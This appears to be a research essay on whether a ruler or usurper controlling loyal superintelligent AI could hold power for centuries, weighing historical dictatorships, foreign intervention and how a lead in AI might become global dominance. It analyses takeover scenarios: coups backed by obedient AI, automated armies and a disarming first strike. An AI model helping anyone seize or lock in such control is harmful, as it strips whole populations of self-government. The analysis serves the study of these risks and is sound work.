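Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that a completely secure ruler would probably become a better person. ASI means artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Herd thinks most people have more goodwill than malice, and that rulers have behaved badly largely because they were competing for power and resources. Many past monarchs had frightened advisers who lied to them, and they risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost the throne. A ruler with a loyal ASI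 would face none of this. He could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself, and get an honest answer to any question. Herd expects that such a ruler would reflect on his values and improve them over decades or centuries.

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90–99%, and of a very bad one at 1–10%, but stresses that he is very unsure. He also stresses that a truly cruel ruler who was secure in power would be a catastrophe. He would prefer that nobody built such systems until people understood them better. He defends concentrated power mainly because he thinks it is less dangerous than giving many competing people AI that can invent new weapons.

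Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom. He argues that nobles mistreated their serfs mostly for money and seldom out of sadism, so a ruler who did not need the money would have no reason to do it. Herd says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models, so this is thin evidence. One commenter replied that he had only shown that powerful people will hurt others for profit or pleasure, which is what most people mean by being bad. The case of King Leopold II of Belgium supports the commenter. Leopold was already rich when his agents began using murder and mutilation to extract rubber from the Congo, which he ruled without a parliament. He could not treat Belgians that way at home, where he had to share power with a parliament.

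Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects people who seize power to be more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people). He allows that some of them behave badly only because it helps them get ahead, and might act more morally once their power was secure. Others might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, and secure power would make it easier for them to act on those desires.

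Security could also improve a ruler's policies without changing his character. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, found that economies grew more slowly when a dictator could expect less time in power, whether because of his age or political danger. It explains this with a model in which a dictator spreads the economy's resources over his expected reign, so one who expects to rule longer has more reason to leave something for later. But this gives him a reason to look after the economy, and if machines did all the work, he could do that without looking after his people.

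Stalin's career counts against a simple version of Herd's claim. He had defeated his main rivals by 1930, yet his police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Herd could reply that Stalin still feared war and conspiracy, and that no ruler has ever had the absolute security Herd has in mind. That is true, but it also means that history cannot confirm Herd's prediction. A kinder ruler might still not give up control. Herd's good outcomes include a ruler who allows free speech and makes everyone prosperous while keeping power for as long as he likes. His subjects would be far better off than under terror, but control would still be locked in.

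### Taiwan

Taiwan's dictatorship gave up control, though its ruler was far from absolutely secure. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist Party imposed martial law there in May 1949, while losing the Chinese civil war, and imprisoned or executed thousands of suspected opponents. Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, who had run the secret police, already headed the government when his father died in 1975, and he became president in 1978.

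In September 1986 opponents founded the Democratic Progressive Party, although the law banned new parties. Chiang did not have them arrested. He lifted martial law in July 1987 and had already announced that no member of his family would succeed him as president. After he died in January 1988, his vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, continued the reforms. Voters elected the whole legislature in 1992 and chose the president directly in 1996. The Nationalists won both elections and did not lose the presidency until 2000.

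Chiang's record as a secret policeman would have made him look safe to anyone choosing a hard-liner. Opposition at home and growing diplomatic isolation gave him reasons to change course, and he was seriously ill with diabetes. He could also expect his party to do well in free elections, because it was rich and well organised and had presided over rapid economic growth. The security that helped in Taiwan was therefore confidence that the rulers could survive losing some control, which is different from being impossible to remove. Chiang was also free to change course because his father was dead and had left nobody with the power to enforce his wishes.

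## Whether rivals abroad would bring the ruler down

A ruler who has dealt with crowds, generals and heirs may still lose power because of other countries. They can defeat his regime in war or stop supporting it. They can also weaken it by example, if its officials see that people elsewhere live better and stop believing in the system they run. In Milan Svolik's figures, foreign intervention removed only 16 of 303 dictators. But that count leaves out rulers whom insiders or rebels overthrew after a foreign power had weakened or abandoned them.

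### Defeat: Nazi Germany

Several people inside Germany tried to remove Adolf Hitler. In September 1938 a group of officers, including the army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, prepared to arrest him if he started a war over Czechoslovakia. Britain and France then agreed at Munich to let him take the territory he wanted, and the plotters gave up. In November 1939 a carpenter named Georg Elser hid a time bomb in a Munich beer hall. It killed eight people, but Hitler had left 13 minutes earlier.

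On 20 July 1944 Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under a table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. The explosion killed four people but only slightly injured Hitler. In Berlin the plotters ordered the reserve army to seize government buildings, using a plan that Hitler had approved for putting down unrest. Major Otto Remer's guard battalion began to obey. Then Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, and Remer turned his men against the plotters. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg that night.

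The German army went on fighting after the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, and about half of Germany's military deaths in the war came in the ten months that followed. In November 1918, by contrast, sailors mutinied and a revolution ended the German monarchy before any enemy army reached Berlin. In 1945 Soviet troops had to take the city street by street. Hitler killed himself on 30 April, and Germany surrendered on 8 May, a little over twelve years after he became chancellor.

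In his chapter for a book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Bryan Caplan argues that only a crushing military defeat could force the Nazis from power. He thinks that once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious internal opposition and would probably have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Caplan adds that nobody pushed Hitler into war, since his generals favoured more caution.

"No serious opposition" goes too far, because Hitler twice escaped death by luck. But those attempts threatened him more than the regime, and the army's behaviour after July 1944 supports Caplan's view of the regime. It is harder to say what would have happened in peacetime. Francisco Franco, who won Spain's civil war with German help, kept his country out of the world war and ruled until he died in 1975. Spain held free elections less than two years later. Hitler might also have died in office, and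 his regime might have ended soon afterwards. But conquest was so central to his aims that a peaceful Nazi Germany would have been a very different regime.

Caplan suggests that such rulers may be especially likely to lose wars, partly because they make the important decisions alone and people are afraid to bring them bad news. In 1941 Joseph Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Hitler declared war on the United States.

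Military defeat can also lead insiders to remove a ruler. Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943, and fifteen days later Benito Mussolini's Grand Council voted against him and the king had him arrested.

### Withdrawn support: Syria under the Assads

Hafez al-Assad was Syria's defence minister in November 1970, when a congress of the ruling Baath party voted to remove him. He had the party's leaders arrested, and hardly anyone resisted. He put relatives and fellow Alawites, a religious minority of roughly a tenth of the population, in command of the most important military units. In 1982 his troops crushed an Islamist uprising in the city of Hama and killed many thousands of people.

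The succession nearly failed twice. While Assad was ill in 1983 and 1984, his brother Rifaat, who commanded the force guarding the regime in Damascus, tried to take over. Assad recovered and sent him abroad. Assad then prepared his eldest son, Bassel, to succeed him, but Bassel died in a car crash in 1994. The next heir was Bashar, an eye doctor training in London. On the day Hafez died in June 2000, parliament lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, Bashar's age.

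In March 2011 police in the southern Syrian city of Deraa arrested and tortured boys who had written slogans against the government. Protests spread, troops fired on them, and a civil war began. Iran supported Bashar al-Assad from the start, according to the German research institute SWP, and built up a network of local and foreign militias. Russia sent loans and weapons, according to USIP's *Iran and Russia Are the Biggest Regional Losers of Assad’s Fall*. This help was not enough, and in July 2015 Assad admitted in a speech that his army was short of men and had given up some areas to hold others.

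Russian aircraft began bombing the rebels that September, while Iran provided the ground forces. Al Majalla's *Six key reasons why Assad fell* credits this support with raising the government's share of Syrian territory from 10% to 63%. Other estimates put the low point closer to a sixth, but either figure suggests that the regime would probably have fallen without help.

On 27 November 2024 rebels attacked from Idlib, a north-western province that the Islamist group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) governed. They took Aleppo within three days and Damascus on 8 December. Assad, whose family had ruled Syria for 54 years, fled to Moscow.

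Neither of Assad's patrons, Russia and Iran, had enough forces in Syria to save him. Russia had about 7,500 personnel there, mostly air crews, special forces and military police, and its war in Ukraine had priority. Iran had brought many of its people home, partly because Israel kept bombing them and partly because Assad was courting Arab governments that wanted less Iranian influence. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad. In late October, Israel had hit Iran's air defences, which gave Iran reason to put its own safety first.

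Assad's army hardly fought. It had lost about half of its pre-war strength of 300,000, according to Hamrakura's *What Led to the Fall of Syria's Assad?* (2024), and the remaining soldiers were badly paid. Assad promised career soldiers a 50% pay rise on 4 December, four days before he fell. Even the Fifth Corps, which Russia had paid for and armed, collapsed. Iranian commanders said afterwards that they could not fight on behalf of troops who were unwilling to fight.

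Chatham House's *The fall of President Bashar al-Assad is a blow to Iran* (2024) stresses that Syrians, not a foreign government, overthrew the regime. SWP thinks the offensive would have been impossible without Turkey's permission, though Turkey probably expected a limited attack that would push Assad into negotiations. These accounts can both be right, because Syrians did the fighting but foreign governments largely determined when the regime's weakness would become fatal. The Russia Program's *Russia and the Collapse of the Assad Regime* recounts that Russian commentators had doubted since 2019 that the regime could survive a serious challenge alone. It lasted another five years because nobody mounted one.

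Losing a patron does not always bring a government down. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, but the communist president, Mohammad Najibullah, held on until April 1992, a few months after Soviet money and fuel stopped. Cuba's regime also lost Soviet aid, and it survived. The Cuban leaders had a loyal army of their own, while Assad had come to rely on foreigners for much of the fighting.

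AI could make foreign support easier to give. Russia could not spare soldiers for Assad in 2024, but a patron with a large automated army might be able to lend part of it without weakening itself much. A usurper who imported his AI systems and chips would also depend on their supplier, a new kind of patron that could cripple his police and army by cutting him off.

### Comparison: losing faith in the system

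Caplan thinks the existence of freer and richer countries is probably the main reason new leaders so often softened totalitarian regimes. News of life abroad leaked in despite censorship. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, so they were the first to stop believing in the system.

The experiences of two Soviet reformers support this. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Boris Yeltsin visited an ordinary supermarket in Houston in September 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people.

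A regime can protect its officials' beliefs by isolating the country, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas. Caplan expects such a state to fall so far behind that its neighbours can eventually remove it at little risk to themselves. On the blog Econlib (2005), he describes a "totalitarian dilemma" in which a regime needs reliable successors to last, but keeping up with its rivals exposes those successors to outside influences.

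Tokugawa Japan fits this prediction well, although it was not totalitarian. The shoguns severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s and remained secure for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and the shogunate could not repel them. It signed treaties that made it look weak, and rebels from Japan's own south-western domains overthrew it in 1868.

North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan. South Koreans have an average income nearly 30 times as high, and the two countries share a border and a language. Isolation keeps most North Koreans ignorant of this, but Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and still did not liberalise when he took power. A commenter on Econlib suggested that a ruling family can pick an heir as brutal as the founder, whereas other dictators eliminate anyone that ruthless as a threat. Another doubted that inheritance selects for effective brutality.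 A simpler explanation is that North Korea's elite would lose everything if the South absorbed the country, so they have reason to keep their system even if they know the South's works better. Nuclear weapons also make invasion very dangerous, however far behind the country falls.

Communist Albania was one of the most closed countries in the world, yet its regime lost power between 1990 and 1992, soon after the other communist governments of Eastern Europe.

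Knowing about a better life also does not always turn people against their rulers. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not receive it. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that access to Western television made East Germans more satisfied with their regime, probably because it entertained them. But they studied ordinary viewers, and Caplan's argument is mainly about officials.

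China's leaders have sent their children to Western universities and still kept the party in power. Caplan would say they kept power by abandoning Mao's policies. He thinks milder dictatorships have much less to fear from comparison with other countries because they can offer people reasonable prosperity. So the argument better explains why regimes change their policies than why they fall. It may hardly apply to a usurper who only wanted power, since he and his allies have no ideals to lose.

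AI might further weaken the effect of comparison with rivals abroad. An isolated country whose AI systems made their own discoveries would have less need to borrow ideas from other countries. The comparison might even come to favor authoritarian countries. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that these countries might build automated industry faster than democracies, because they can force people to save more and ignore environmental rules.

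### How a lead in AI could become dominance

The case for very long control assumes that the ruler has no serious rivals left. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, 2025) is about how a country might reach that position without a war. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets bigger, and an early lead would widen.

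In an invented example, each country's yearly growth rate is 1% for every unit of output it has. The leader starts with three units and initially grows at 3%, while the follower starts with two and initially grows at 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 98% |

Both countries follow the same formula, *Y*₀ / (1 − 0.01*Y*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *t* is the number of years. The formula soon gives the leader infinite output, so it must fail before then, but it only has to hold until the leader is so far ahead that the follower no longer matters.

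Trade makes it harder for the leading country to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries traded among themselves, they would be the larger economy and would pull ahead. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

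No country makes everything it needs, so cutting itself off would also hurt the leading country. Davidson thinks it might accept the damage if growth were so fast that it could recover within weeks.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leading country had to discover, and the leading country's own companies would want to sell abroad. For example, American AI might teach workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Stopping this would take a huge, well-coordinated effort. Davidson suggests that a small group that had staged a coup might make that effort, because it would want dominance for its own sake and could use obedient AI to control the economy. An alliance of democracies might also make it, to outgrow authoritarian countries.

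A lead in output could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would be very hard to catch up with.

Even a company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. If it had $1 trillion of machinery that could copy itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. But he expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would be far too slow for a company to outgrow the world.

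Davidson deliberately leaves out war, and this is the largest gap in the argument. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to become powerless within a few years would have a strong reason to act first. MacAskill and Moorhouse say China would have this reason if the United States pulled far ahead. They also warn that a country close to building a reliable missile defence might provoke an attack before the defence was ready.

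### How far ahead anyone is

Public evidence suggests that AI capabilities have spread quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best models by about three months on average since 2023. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI measures the lag by how long followers take to match the leader's score on an index that combines many tests. The index covers only released models, so the true gap is larger if companies don't release their best systems.

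The equipment is much more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample and China about 15%, though the sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

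This concentration helps the United States but also gives other countries leverage over it. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes how such bottlenecks become more valuable as AI improves. Leicht also warns that the United States would have a reason to rebuild the missing industries at home and then stop buying from its foreign suppliers.

China is close to or ahead of the United States in AI talent and research. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32% for American ones, and receive nearly 70% of AI patents, though patent counts are a poor measure of quality. The United States leads by far in private investment, with about $109 billion in 2024 against $9 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

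American policy might not produce the kind of lead that Davidson describes. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presents technology exports as one way to achieve American dominance in AI. Exports earn money and make customers dependent, but they also spread the technology that a country trying to outgrow the world would have to keep to itself.

### What a few months could be worth

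A lag of seven months is probably too short to matter at the usual pace of technology. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade, which would make seven months equal to almost six years of ordinary progress. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares the effect to cyclists going downhill, where the gap in seconds stays the same but the distance between them keeps growing.

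A six-month lead would put the leader 1.4 times ahead if its capabilities doubled every year, and 64 times ahead if they doubled every month. The lead could also get longer. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. He thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough to outgrow the world, and months might be, if nobody attacked or imposed a severe embargo.

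But fast progress in software may not last. If it slowed while the leader was still building factories and robots, followers would soon have equally good AI and perhaps several years to catch up.

The American nuclear monopoly is the best historical test of how much a lead of a few years helps. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. In between, the Americans also had roughly half of the world's manufacturing, but they did not try to disarm the Soviet Union by force. They had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and a war would have been enormously destructive. Soviet spies and Stalin's decision to put the bomb ahead of almost everything else shortened the lead. Caplan likewise argues that modern communications would prevent a first mover in AI from keeping its monopoly long enough to reorder world politics. But a usurper might be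 more willing than Harry Truman was to use such a lead, and AI might make a disarming attack more reliable than it would have been in 1948.

### World government

Countries could also stop being rivals by agreeing to a shared government. Caplan thinks a world government is unlikely soon but could form gradually over centuries, much as the European Union grew out of a trade bloc. Fear of shared dangers such as climate change or engineered diseases could speed this up. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that governments might agree to stronger global rule to manage very fast technological progress.

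Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically but fears that it might later become totalitarian. With no freer country left for comparison, it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that unhappy citizens would have nowhere else to go. Caplan puts the chance of a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if the number does not fall. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers his overall figure of 5% much too high, though partly because it takes him to mean totalitarianism that never ends.

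The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system by preventing a totalitarian world government from forming. A reader replying to Caplan in 2005 added that under such a government, a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Levitsky and Way found that revolutionary regimes owe much of their unity to enemies abroad, which partly supports the reader's argument. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, endless war between three totalitarian states helps keep all of them in power.

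### One country or the whole world

A usurper who controls one country among several powers is in a very different position from one who has no rivals left, though the difference may hardly matter in the short run. Suppose he faces a 5% yearly risk of removal, and foreign intervention accounts for a twentieth of that risk, as in Svolik's figures. Eliminating the risk of intervention would raise his chance of lasting thirty years only from 21% to 23%.

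Even a small yearly risk from abroad adds up over centuries. If AI removed every danger except foreign intervention, a regime would have a 0.25% chance of falling each year. It would have a 93% chance of lasting thirty years, a 47% chance of lasting 300 and an 8% chance of lasting a thousand. The real risk would depend on how aggressive its neighbours were and whether it had nuclear weapons, but no regime with strong rivals can count on surviving for a thousand years.

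Historical evidence covers only rulers who had rivals, or at least foreigners beyond their reach. The state of Qin came as close as any to removing its rivals when it conquered the last of the other Chinese kingdoms in 221 BC. Its First Emperor died in 210 BC, and rebels inside the empire destroyed his dynasty within about four years. Qin's fall shows that a dynasty can defeat every neighbouring state and still be overthrown by its own subjects, at least while it needs them to farm and fight.
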